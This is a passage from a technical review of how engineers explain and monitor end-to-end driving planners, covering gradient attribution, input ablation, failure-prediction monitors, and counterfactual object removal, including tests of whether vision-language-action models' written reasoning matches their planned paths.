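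The researchers used gradients to plot how strongly the waypoints responded to each input over the course of a drive. The paper doesn't compare these plots with the driving scores, so the comparison in the table below and the explanations that follow are this report's interpretation of the results.

| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score | Where the gradient was high |
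|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% | 0.96 | – |
| Routing | 20.64 | 29.03% | 0.64 | Turns, obstacle ahead |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47% | 0.69 | Right turn |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% | 0.68 | Junctions |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.66 | 80.82% | 0.66 | Turns, obstacle avoidance |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36% | 0.93 | Stop line away from a junction |
| Previous speed | 93.92 | 99.59% | 0.94 | None reported |
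| Map | 94.55 | 99.78% | 0.94 | Turns, junctions |
| Obstacles | 94.86 | 98.43% | 0.95 | Obstacle ahead |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25% | 0.95 | Junctions, stop lines |
| Command | 96.61 | 99.11% | 0.97 | Turns |

Routing and the target point, the two inputs with the largest effects, can't appear in a Grad-CAM map, and neither can the yaw-rate history in *AutoE2E*. When either routing or the target point is missing, the car completes less than half of a 70-metre route on average, but an engineer who looked only at the maps would see no sign of this.

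The differences among the last five inputs are too small to rank them. A drop from 100 to 50 on a single route would lower the average over 32 routes by 1.56 points, more than any of those five changes. The paper reports no repeated runs for this experiment. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports standard deviations of 1 to 6 points over three evaluations for seven earlier CARLA networks, although on much longer routes. The rise of 1.31 points without the command is therefore not evidence that the command lowers the score.

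The scoring rules may also explain why stop signs seem not to matter. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) point out in *PlanT 2.0* that a car could ignore stop signs completely in the first version of CARLA's public leaderboard. The earlier planner PlanT did so and still matched the expert's performance there. DriveInsight's paper takes its metrics from the CARLA leaderboard, and its list of infractions includes traffic signals but not stop signs. If running a stop sign carried no penalty on these routes, zeroing the stop-sign input could have changed the driving without changing the score.

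The gradients also have a scale problem, because their units differ between inputs. A gradient for speed might be in metres of path per metre per second, while one for a stop sign depends on how the network encodes stop signs. It is reasonable to compare one input's gradient at different times, and a rise at junctions is probably meaningful. But ranking the inputs by the height of their curves would require a common unit, which the paper doesn't provide.

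### Effects in one moment and effects on average

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that each gradient applies to a single moment, while a driving score covers a whole set of drives. The obstacle list can affect the path only when an obstacle is nearby. Removing the list lowered the driving score by an average of 0.44 points per route, or about 14 points in total over the 32 routes. That total could come from a single route where the list mattered a lot.

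In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without using gradients. They removed one road user at a time from the internal list of SparseDrive, a planner tested on nuScenes, and used positions and speeds to judge which road users could physically affect the car. On average, removing a road user that could affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as far as removing one that couldn't. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant road user displaced the plan as much as a relevant one, so averaging alone can hide large effects. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the usual open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres.

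Averaging probably doesn't fully explain DriveInsight's results. The command and the map can matter on every route with a turn, and turns are common in a benchmark that includes junction manoeuvres.

### When either input is enough

DriveInsight often receives the same information twice. The bird's-eye-view features contain the road and the vehicles on it, and the routing already shows where the car should turn. The researchers suggest that the planner tolerated noise and random masking in the map because it had learned the road layout from the bird's-eye-view features.

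Two lane markings that are each enough to steer by are redundant in the same way. The standard form of such examples comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*:

$$y=\min(1,\,a+b),\qquad a=b=1.$$

Both gradients are zero and removing either input changes nothing, but removing both takes $y$ from 1 to 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues propose comparing the input with a reference state. With $a=b=0$ as the reference, each input contributes 0.5. This is more sensible, but one number per input still can't show how the inputs work together. The Shapley values for $y=\min(a,b)$ at $a=b=1$ are also 0.5 each, even though both inputs are necessary there. Only removing inputs in combination can distinguish a planner that needs either input from one that needs both.

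In DriveInsight, unlike in this example, the gradients for the obstacle list were not zero when an obstacle was ahead, so the planned path did respond to the list. The driving score may not have captured that response. Suppose the obstacle list and the bird's-eye-view features each add 3 m/s² of braking, and 3 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. The total braking is the sum of the two contributions, so its gradient with respect to each is 1. Removing the list halves the braking from 6 to 3 m/s², but the car still stops in time and the score stays the same. Measuring the change in the planned path, in metres, would reveal that the plan relies on the list even when the drive succeeds without it.

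The results for obstacles fit this account. Masking parts of the bird's-eye-view features made collisions more likely even with the obstacle list intact, so the list does not fully make up for the masked features. The planner may well be able to do without the list when the features are intact, though. One could test this by removing the list and masking the obstacles' positions in the features at the same time. If doing both caused far more collisions than the sum of the separate effects, the list was serving as a backup.

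Traffic lights are a counterexample. They are visible in the camera images, and the front-camera map highlights them, but zeroing the traffic-light input still lowered the score by 45.56 points. The supplied colour was always correct in training, so training did little to make the network learn to recognise the colour from the image. A highlighted traffic light in the camera map is therefore poor evidence that this planner can obey the light using the camera image alone.

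Hiding inputs at random during training probably made the planner less dependent on any single input. If two inputs were each hidden 10% of the time, independently, exactly one would be missing in 18% of the training examples and both in only 1%. The planner would therefore get much more practice driving with one missing than with both missing. This training also makes a missing input more familiar at test time, which is an advantage over masking photographs. But the small effects in the table may then be a result of the training, and weak evidence about a planner that always had every input. The paper doesn't specify which inputs the researchers hid or how often, so it's hard to judge how much the training contributed to those small effects.

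### Gradients as estimates of a removal

Researchers who study language models have measured how badly a gradient can misjudge an intervention. They replace the activation $a$ of one component with another value $a+\delta$ and record the change in an output $M$. Since doing this for every component is slow, they often estimate the change from the gradient instead. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true change as

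$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta+\text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The gradient estimate keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the replacement, not from the component itself.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) describes false negatives in attention layers, where an attention weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes but can change a lot when its input is replaced. DriveInsight's planning module also uses attention, so a flat gradient curve doesn't show that the planner ignores an input.

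Adding the second term helps in smooth networks, but not in the redundancy example. The output is flat around $a=b=1$, so the second derivatives are zero too, and the estimate for removing both inputs stays at 0 instead of −1. Zhang and Wang also propose recomputing the estimate at several points between the original inputs and their removal. With five steps from $a=b=1$ to $a=b=0$, the first three contribute nothing and the last two contribute −0.4 each, for a total of −0.8. This is much closer to the true value of −1, but only because the calculation moved both inputs at once.

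### When zeroing and editing disagree

Two interventions on the same input can also give opposite results. Zeroing either the routing or the target point ruined DriveInsight's driving, but replacing just one of them with a different route or target hardly changed the car's behaviour. When the researchers changed both to match, the car followed the new route, even into the wrong lane or towards the edge of the road.

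This can happen, for example, in an invented planner that moves the car sideways by $\min(r,t)$ and forwards by $\min(R,T)$. Here $r$ and $t$ are the sideways movements given by the routing and the target point, and $R$ and $T$ are their distances ahead. On a straight road, $r=t=0$. Editing the routing to $r=3$ metres changes nothing, because $\min(3,0)=0$, but setting both $r$ and $t$ to 3 metres moves the car 3 metres sideways. Zeroing the routing makes $R=0$, so the car stops.

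In coordinates measured from the car, zero is the car's own position, so setting the route to zero may act as an instruction to stay still. This can't fully explain DriveInsight's result, because the infraction score also fell to 0.64, and a car that stood still would have committed fewer infractions. Still, setting an input to zero isn't always a neutral way to remove it.

The same difficulty applies to speed, because 0 m/s is also a real speed. Zeroing the current speed lowered the score by 6.69 points, a modest effect compared with the ego-status shortcuts on nuScenes. When the researchers fed the planner a constant 0 m/s, it planned waypoints very close together and the car crept forward as if starting from rest. At a constant 10 m/s, it accelerated but still avoided obstacles. Changing a green light to red in the structured input made it brake before the stop line. The paper describes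 these edits but does not report how often each one worked.

The large effects of routing and the target point may have more to do with lane geometry than with knowing the destination. Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of a CARLA planner. The one given target points completed 84% of its routes, and the one given commands such as "turn right" completed 56%. When Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lanes, planners that used target points steered towards the nearest one, which lay in the middle of a lane. This corrected small errors, but when the nearest target point was beyond a bend, the car cut the corner. DriveInsight's routing supplies such a point every metre, which would also explain why it can do without the command.

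Moving an object can expose a fault that removing it would miss. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images, on a construction site that blocks the lane. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign, the planner no longer steered around the site, so it evidently relied on the cones. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. Removal alone would have suggested that the planner reacts sensibly to obstacles, and so would an attribution map highlighting the cones.

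### Attention weights as another reading

The DriveInsight paper also plots attention weights. One part of the attention layer responded mostly to obstacles and bird's-eye-view features and another mostly to speed, and this pattern stayed fairly constant during a drive. The paper presents this consistency as a basis for explaining the planner's behaviour, but doesn't check the weights against the ablation scores.

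Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, made such a check on PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed one object at a time and defined its relevance as

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\;\frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right),$$

where $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed and $\mathrm{ADE}_o$ is the average displacement of the planned path. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is above 1. The two limits are high because merely reordering the list of objects, with nothing removed, could change the plan by almost that much.

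On straight roads with one lane per direction, attention summed over all layers identified 98.3% of the relevant objects. In scenes with two relevant objects, it found fewer than half. It also flagged many irrelevant objects. Even with a stricter setting, when attention picked out a single object, removal confirmed the choice only 27.9% of the time on straight single-lane roads and about 51% of the time at junctions.

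Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the planner attends to the car ahead because its expert adjusted speed to that car, whether or not the car was slow enough to matter. Redundancy could also explain some of the false alarms. In a dense queue, removing the car directly ahead leaves another a few metres beyond it, and the planned speed may change by less than 2 m/s. The removal test would then class the first car as irrelevant, even though the planner is slowing for the queue.

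## Using attribution maps to predict planning errors and collisions

An attribution map can help predict failures even if it doesn't show what the network relies on. If maps look different in the seconds before a car leaves the road, software can use that difference to raise an alarm. This only requires the maps to correlate with failure, which engineers can check on drives whose outcomes they already know.

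*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) proposed training a second network to predict a driving network's steering error from its saliency maps. This requires many recorded errors, whereas ThirdEye, a later tool, needs only examples of normal driving.

### ThirdEye's failure score

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) monitored a network with the same convolutional layers as PilotNet while it kept a simulated car in its lane. For each frame, they made a SmoothGrad map by averaging the input gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image. They preferred SmoothGrad to Grad-CAM partly because they mistakenly believed that Grad-CAM doesn't work for networks that predict a quantity such as a steering angle.

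The software reduces each map to a single score, and Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. One score is the average heat. Another is the average change in heat since the previous frame:

$$\nabla h_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\big(h_t(p)-h_{t-1}(p)\big),$$

where $h_t(p)$ is the heat at pixel $p$ in frame $t$ and $N$ is the number of values in the map. The last score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map into two numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on maps from normal driving, it rebuilds unusual maps badly. For all three scores, an alarm sounds when the score rises above a threshold that only about 5% of normal driving should exceed.

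The reasons given for the first two scores don't fit their definitions well. Stocco and colleagues expected heat to be weaker and more scattered when the network is having difficulty, but the alarm responds to a high average. The change score is meant to detect maps that keep shifting, but as written, the formula equals the average heat in one frame minus the average in the frame before. If all the heat moved from the road to the sky without changing in total, the score would be zero. The software may take the absolute value of each pixel's change, which would fix this, but the paper doesn't mention it.

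The test drives contained 349 failures, in which the car left the track. They came from 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness and 20 laps driven by deliberately damaged networks, such as ones trained on mislabelled images. The baseline was SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera images and uses nothing from inside the driving network.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, later repeated the comparison on the same sets of drives. They also tested deep ensembles, in which several networks with different random starting weights predict the steering angle and their disagreement is the warning. In the table, precision is the percentage of alarms that were correct, and recall is the percentage of failures that had a warning. All figures are averages over alarms one, two and three seconds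 ahead of a failure.

| Monitor | Precision, 2022 | Recall, 2022 | F3, 2022 | Precision, 2024 | Recall, 2024 | F3, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change score | 44 | 99 | 85 | 24 | 88 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 31 | 86 | 57 | 60 | 79 | 75 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | – | – | – | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | – | – | – | 96 | 94 | 94 |

F3 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into $10PR/(9P+R)$, which gives recall much more weight because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. A detector can therefore score well despite many false alarms. If a quarter of all test windows preceded a failure, an alarm that was always on would have a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and an F3 of 77.

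### Why the order reversed

ThirdEye performed much better than SelfOracle in the 2022 study but worse in the 2024 study. Grewal and colleagues attribute the change to how the time windows were measured. The 2022 study counted every 15 frames as one second, although the drives came from different computers with different frame rates. The 2024 study used each drive's actual frame rate.

The thresholds also changed. In 2022 both monitors used the 5% false-alarm level, while in 2024 each used the level that gave it the best results, which was 1% for SelfOracle. A stricter threshold usually means fewer false alarms, so it probably explains part of SelfOracle's rise in precision from 31% to 60%.

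ThirdEye still did clearly better on the damaged networks, with an F3 of 84 against 57 for SelfOracle. In extreme weather SelfOracle scored higher, 92 to 66. This makes sense, because a damaged network drives on sunny images that look normal to SelfOracle, while the network's gradients may be quite unusual.

It is less clear that ThirdEye detects an approaching failure. According to the description of the procedure, Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms on sunny laps driven by the undamaged network (though they also write that they measured precision in abnormal conditions). If so, an alarm that stayed on for a damaged network's entire lap would catch every failure on that lap with no false alarms. The 2022 recall fell only from 100% one second before a failure to 98% three seconds before, as it would for an alarm that was on most of the time. Counting alarms during the safe parts of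 the same laps would show whether ThirdEye responds to approaching failures or is on most of the time.

The ensembles' lead also calls for some caution, because Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for them and seem to have run these on images recorded while other networks were driving. If so, disagreement in the ensemble would show that a scene was difficult for healthy networks, which isn't quite the same as uncertainty in the network that was driving. On this evidence, the ensembles are still the better alarm, and ThirdEye was 105 times slower. *XMutant* (2025), which reuses ThirdEye's change score to test driving networks, found that the best attribution method depends on the application and on whether the test covers a single prediction or a whole drive.

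### Searching for the regions that determine a path

ThirdEye monitored one camera and one steering angle. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Le Yang and colleagues made maps for BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three planners that turn images from six cameras into a path. Their software, which doesn't use gradients, divides the images into small regions that follow colour boundaries. It then searches for the regions that matter most to the path by covering parts of the images and rerunning the planner.

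Let $\hat y$ be the planned path on the full images, $\hat y(S)$ the path when only the regions in a set $S$ remain visible, and $V$ the set of all regions. The score of $S$ is

$$F(S)=-\lambda_{\text{suf}}\,\|\hat y(S)-\hat y\|_2+\lambda_{\text{nec}}\,\|\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\|_2 .$$

The first term penalises a set that can't reproduce the path by itself, and the second rewards a set whose removal changes the path. The two $\lambda$ values are weights. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the region that raises $F$ the most. The size of that rise becomes the region's value in the heatmap.

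This handles redundant inputs much better than removing them one at a time. Suppose the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the path in place, and hiding both moves it by 1 metre. With both weights set to 1, the search proceeds as follows:

| Selected regions | Path error if only these are visible | Path change if these are hidden | $F$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 m | 0 m | −1 | – |
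| Left marking | 0 m | 0 m | 0 | 1 |
| Both markings | 0 m | 1 m | 1 | 1 |

Both markings receive the same heat, although hiding either one alone would have changed nothing. The method still has trouble with unfamiliar images, perhaps more than most methods do, because all six images are almost entirely blank early in the search.

Trying every region at every step would take too long, so the software first groups neighbouring regions and ranks the groups. It then ranks the regions within each group, keeping the order of the groups fixed.

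### Three numbers for each map

Yang and colleagues scale the map's values to sum to 1 across all pixels of all six cameras, then summarize it with three statistics.

The first is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of heat at pixel $i$. Heat spread evenly over $n$ pixels gives $H=\log n$, so halving the number of highlighted pixels lowers $H$ by $\log 2$, or 0.69. The second is the spread within a camera, meaning the average squared distance of the heat from its centre in that image. Cameras with more heat count for more. Two bright spots in opposite corners have low entropy but a large spread, so the two statistics can differ considerably.

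The third is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. If $m_c$ is the total heat in camera $c$, then

$$G=\frac{\sum_c\sum_{c'}|m_c-m_{c'}|}{2\cdot 6\sum_c m_c}.$$

It is 0 when all six cameras have equal heat and 5/6 when one camera has all of it.

All three rest on the idea that a planner that relies too heavily on one small region or one camera should be fragile, because a shadow or a bit of dirt in the wrong place could change its path. Stocco and colleagues started from nearly the opposite intuition, that scattered heat is a sign of trouble. The tables in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* don't show which is right, because they report every association as a positive number in the direction of higher risk. They show that entropy is related to path error, but not whether the errors came with low or high entropy.

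Scaling the heat also hides how much the cameras matter, as rescaling a Grad-CAM map does. If the search ranks every region and no gain is negative, the gains sum to $(\lambda_{\text{suf}}+\lambda_{\text{nec}})D$, where $D$ is how far the path moves when all six images are blank. Dividing the gains by this total removes $D$.

### Results on nuScenes

The test used recorded drives from the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. For each planner, Yang and colleagues fitted two simple models that combined the three statistics, one to predict path error and the other to predict whether the planned path would hit something. As a control, they fitted the same models using the number and layout of visible objects in the images instead of the three statistics.

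The table gives the rank correlation with path error and the AUROC for collisions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collision case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Planner | Correlation, map statistics | Correlation, objects | AUROC, map statistics | AUROC, objects | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.310 | 0.137 | 0.768 | 0.611 | 0.792 |
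| UniAD | 0.299 | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.552 | 0.773 |
| GenAD | 0.307 | 0.231 | 0.765 | 0.635 | 0.795 |

The map statistics contain information about risk that the object counts don't. The result also held when Yang and colleagues fitted the models on 80% of the scenes and tested them on the rest. The average AUROC over 20 random splits was between 0.763 and 0.782.

A correlation of 0.3 is still weak and leaves most of the differences in path error unexplained. The predictions are more clearly useful for finding the worst frames. An engineer who reviewed the 10% of held-out frames with the highest predicted error would find 40% to 42% of the worst tenth, compared with 10% if they picked frames at random. Reviewing the top 20% would find 61% to 64%. This could save a lot of time reviewing recordings, although an engineer who stopped at the top 10% would miss more than half of the worst frames.

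The score would be much less useful as a collision alarm. Collisions are rare in these tests, though the paper doesn't report how rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 planned paths lead to a collision. With an AUROC of about 0.77, an alarm might catch 70 of them but also go off for 30% of the 9,900 safe paths. With those 2,970 false alarms, only one alarm in 43 would be correct.

The best predictor of path error also differs between planners. Entropy was the best single predictor for BridgeAD (0.285) and UniAD (0.219) but had almost no relation to path error for GenAD (0.035), where the best was the spread within cameras (0.298). An engineer would have to refit the model for every new planner. This difference also makes over-reliance a less convincing explanation, since heat concentrated in a small part of the scene should predict larger errors for GenAD too.

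### The same statistics from randomly masked images

To check that the signal didn't depend on their own search, Yang and colleagues replaced it with RISE, a method introduced in *RISE* (2018). RISE covers random parts of the image many times and records the output each time. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it, the heat of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\,M_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]},$$

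where $M$ is a random mask, $M_i$ is 1 if the pixel stays visible and 0 if it doesn't, and $f$ is the output being explained. This is simply the average output over all the masks that left the pixel visible.

With RISE maps, AUROC fell to 0.642 for BridgeAD, 0.651 for UniAD and 0.728 for GenAD, an average of 0.67, so the signal is weaker but still present. Yang and colleagues think RISE did worse because its maps are less faithful. They measured the faithfulness of both methods by insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better) on 1,000 samples. The comparison also included EAGLE, a slower search that ranks individual regions without grouping them first.

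| Planner and method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD, RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD, grouped search | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| BridgeAD, EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| UniAD, RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD, grouped search | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| UniAD, EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| GenAD, RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD, grouped search | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |
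| GenAD, EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |

The grouped search outperforms RISE on every planner, but the comparison favors it, as it favors object masking, because it chooses regions by much the same test used to score them.

It is less certain that more faithful maps give better warnings. Among the three planners, RISE had its lowest insertion score on GenAD, where it predicted collisions best, and its highest on UniAD, where it predicted them only about as well as on BridgeAD. Three planners are too few to establish a pattern. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to compute the three statistics from EAGLE's maps, which have the best scores of all, and see whether the predictions improve.

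The results may also be weaker because RISE gives nonzero values to pixels that don't affect the network's output. Each such pixel gets the average output over all masks. Unless the software subtracts this constant, the map is more uniform, and its entropy and Gini coefficient vary less from frame to frame.

None of these methods is fast enough to run in a moving car, since even the fastest needs 174 seconds per sample. Yang and colleagues suggest using gradient-based maps to speed this up. A version of Grad-CAM for waypoints, like the one for DriveInsight, would be an obvious candidate, but its coarse grid and averaged gradients could change all three statistics. Neither these results nor those from ThirdEye show that Grad-CAM maps would predict failures.

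### What else could link concentrated maps to errors

Even if errors coincide with concentrated maps, the concentration may not cause them. When a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, a good planner should respond mostly to the pedestrian, so the map should concentrate on them. A collision is also more likely in that frame because someone is close. Concentrated maps and collisions would then occur together even if the planner was relying on exactly the right thing. The object counts only partly rule this out, since they don't measure how close the nearest pedestrian is.

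To test whether concentrated heat causes planning errors, researchers would have to change the concentration while keeping the scenes the same. They could train two versions of a planner, one with a penalty for concentrated heat, and compare their errors. The nearest existing evidence suggests that concentration helps, since the network Porres and colleagues trained to concentrate its attention on chosen objects drove better afterward. But attention weights aren't the same as heat from a region search.

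Successful prediction doesn't show that a map is faithful either. SelfOracle predicts many failures without any access to the driving network, so a score can work well just by detecting difficult images. A useful control would calculate the same three statistics from the output of an edge detector, or from the maps of an untrained planner. If those predicted collisions equally well, the result would not depend on what the trained planner relies on.

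### Whether a monitor needs the map at all

For UniAD, the car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with path error, compared with 0.299 for the three map statistics combined. A faster car covers more ground, so the same mistake in timing produces a larger error in metres. Adding the map statistics still improved a model that used speed and nine other measurements of the scene, raising its correlation from 0.405 to 0.478.

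The results for those ten measurements are harder to trust on GenAD. Together, the measurements predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.477, worse than guessing, although speed alone reached 0.648. A model fitted and tested on the same frames should normally do at least as well as its best input, so the low AUROC may be due more to a poor fit than to a lack of information in the scene.

Yang and colleagues deliberately left out anything calculated from the planned path, such as its length or curvature, because it would be too closely related to the error. That is reasonable for studying what the maps contain, but a monitor in the car already has the planned path, so a map is only worth computing if it improves on predictions made from the path alone.

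Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this for a planner's internal features rather than attribution maps. On nuScenes, they trained small networks to predict when VAD's average path error would exceed 2 metres. The planner's internal features gave an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.924 for the car's motion, the route command and the planned path, and 0.917 for everything together. The comparison is a little unfair because path error is calculated from the planned path. But the planned path and motion also better predicted contact with the road boundary (0.818 against 0.780), which depends on a map of the road that neither monitor received.

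All these nuScenes tests are open loop, so a "collision" is a planned path that overlaps a recorded obstacle. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, including Yang, 2026) instead tests closed-loop driving in CARLA and uses the planner's internal features directly rather than attribution maps. Its monitor predicts whether the car will crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within two seconds. AUROC was 0.833 for DriveTransformer, 0.868 for UniAD and 0.853 for VAD, compared with 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810 for a monitor that tracks how much the plan and controls change from moment to moment. With false alarms limited to 5% of safe frames, the feature-based monitor warned of 50% to 73% of the failures.

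Each reading took 2 to 6 milliseconds. Liang and colleagues didn't use the same drives to test an attribution map or a classifier like Advani and colleagues' best one, which was trained on the car's motion and planned path.

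## Removing objects from the camera image and changing internal features

An attribution map highlights the parts of a street scene that a planner may rely on, and researchers can now test this directly. They can repaint the camera image without a chosen object and rerun the planner, or change a feature inside the planner and record how the planned path changes. Both methods measure an effect that Grad-CAM only estimates from gradients, although a badly repainted image or a wrongly labelled feature can still mislead.

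### Repainting the street without one object

A generative image editor replaces an object with plausible road or pavement, which avoids the unfamiliar patches and holes left by masking tests such as Li, Chan and Chen's.

Earlier editing methods used image generators to search for edits that would reverse a driving network's decision, such as "stop". STEEX (2022) looks for small changes in the appearance of the scene, and OCTET (2023) can also move objects. Such an edit shows that one change is enough to reverse the decision, but it doesn't rank the objects in the scene by their influence on the decision, because many other edits might have worked too.

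*What Do They See?* ranks objects by how far a driving model's planned path moves when each one is removed from the image. The researchers took 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, each with 6 to 32 detected objects, and used an editor to paint out one object at a time. They compared the paths that Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA driving model, planned for the original and edited images. On average, removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Among the lights whose colour the software could recognise, removing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23. Grad-CAM can't give these figures because its heatmap values can't be converted into metres.

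The rankings within a scene were much less stable than these averages. Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, so the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds. Only 39.7% of the top three objects stayed in the top three, and an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. Purely random ranks would vary by about 7.5 places in a scene of 15 objects, so the rankings contain some information, but a ranking from one run is unreliable. The researchers suggest that the model draws on many objects at once. Some of the instability may be noise, which the researchers could have measured by rerunning the unedited images with different seeds.

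The editor also has to fill in the area behind the object with a made-up background. If it paints an open lane where a bus stood, the planner may respond to the open lane as well as to the missing bus. This problem grows with the object's size, and the top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second. Large objects are often close to the car and so more likely to matter. Repainting equally large patches of empty road would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

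Even if the image editing is perfect, removing one object at a time can miss relevant objects when another object has the same effect. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* describes a car waiting to turn left while two vehicles approach. Removing either vehicle changes nothing, because the other still blocks the turn. The paper therefore starts with an empty road and adds one object at a time, which correctly identifies both vehicles as relevant. However, this method can miss objects that matter only in combination. For example, an oncoming car may matter only because a parked van forces the planner into the oncoming lane, and adding the oncoming car alone would miss that. The method is also easier to apply to the paper's planner, which accepts a list of objects, than to a camera image, where emptying the road takes many edits.

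### Removing the object that a model names as its reason

Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model, a type of driving model that can output a written explanation along with its path. The explanation may name an object, such as a stopped truck, and an engineer might treat the named object much like a highlighted region in an attribution map. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026) tests these explanations by removing the named object.

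The researchers removed objects from the camera images given to three models: AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. Software located each object in every relevant camera view and tracked it from frame to frame, and people corrected the object's outline. An image editor called ObjectClear then removed the object and its shadow, reflections and glare, since the glow of a removed car's taillights could still reveal the car. Five annotators gave ObjectClear's edits an average rating of 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for two other editors. The researchers edited scenes for 157 named objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, drawn from 349 recorded driving events.

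The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the removed object, but the paths didn't always match the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers compared texts and paths by eye, and they don't report how often the two disagreed or how far the removals moved the paths.

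They do give distances for a related test, in which they changed the model's written reasoning before it planned the path and left the images alone. They judged the size of each effect against how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They also subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, since any change of wording can move the path slightly. The table shows average displacements. They used a fourth model, ORION, only in this test.

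| Model and dataset | Cameras blanked | Different decision written in | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM (nuScenes) | 2.37 m | 0.20 m | 0.45 m |
| ORION, DriveLM (nuScenes) | 2.41 m | −0.02 m | 0.18 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 2.58 m | 0.26 m | 0.67 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 3.24 m | 0.48 m | 0.22 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 3.28 m | 0.64 m | 0.01 m |

Replacing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text with a different one moved its path about a fifth as much as blanking its cameras did. This was the largest effect of any such edit. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to removing the text than to changing its meaning.

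Camera blanking is a rough unit of measurement. A set of black images is even further from a network's training data than one black patch, and some of the 3.28 metres may be a response to the unusual input. The average can also hide scenes, such as junctions, where a planner needs its cameras far more than it does on a straight road.

The explanations also described the unedited paths poorly. In the 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's text specified left or right, the path ended on that side only 71 times, compared with 66 of 74 for AutoVLA on the same dataset. Road shape may explain some mismatches, because a car that moves right to get around a truck on a left-hand bend can still end up to the left of its starting direction.

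### Masking vision, recent motion and written reasoning

*CausalDriveBench*, from September 2026, tests models with 7,285 questions about which parts of a nuScenes scene affect the car and what would happen if the scene changed. It sorts visible objects into three groups. An object is active if removing it over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if one realistic change within half a second could make it active, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. All other visible objects are distractors.

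Removing an object that doesn't currently affect the planned path can't show whether the planner is able to respond to it. For example, a good planner's path may stay the same when an editor removes a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, even though the planner would brake if the pedestrian stepped out. To test for that response, an engineer has to move a pedestrian into the road.

These labels describe what should matter to a driver, not what a particular planner uses. A language model drafted the labels, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the scenes. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with the error of the planned path (about −0.1). A model that correctly answers that a red light matters may therefore still plan badly.

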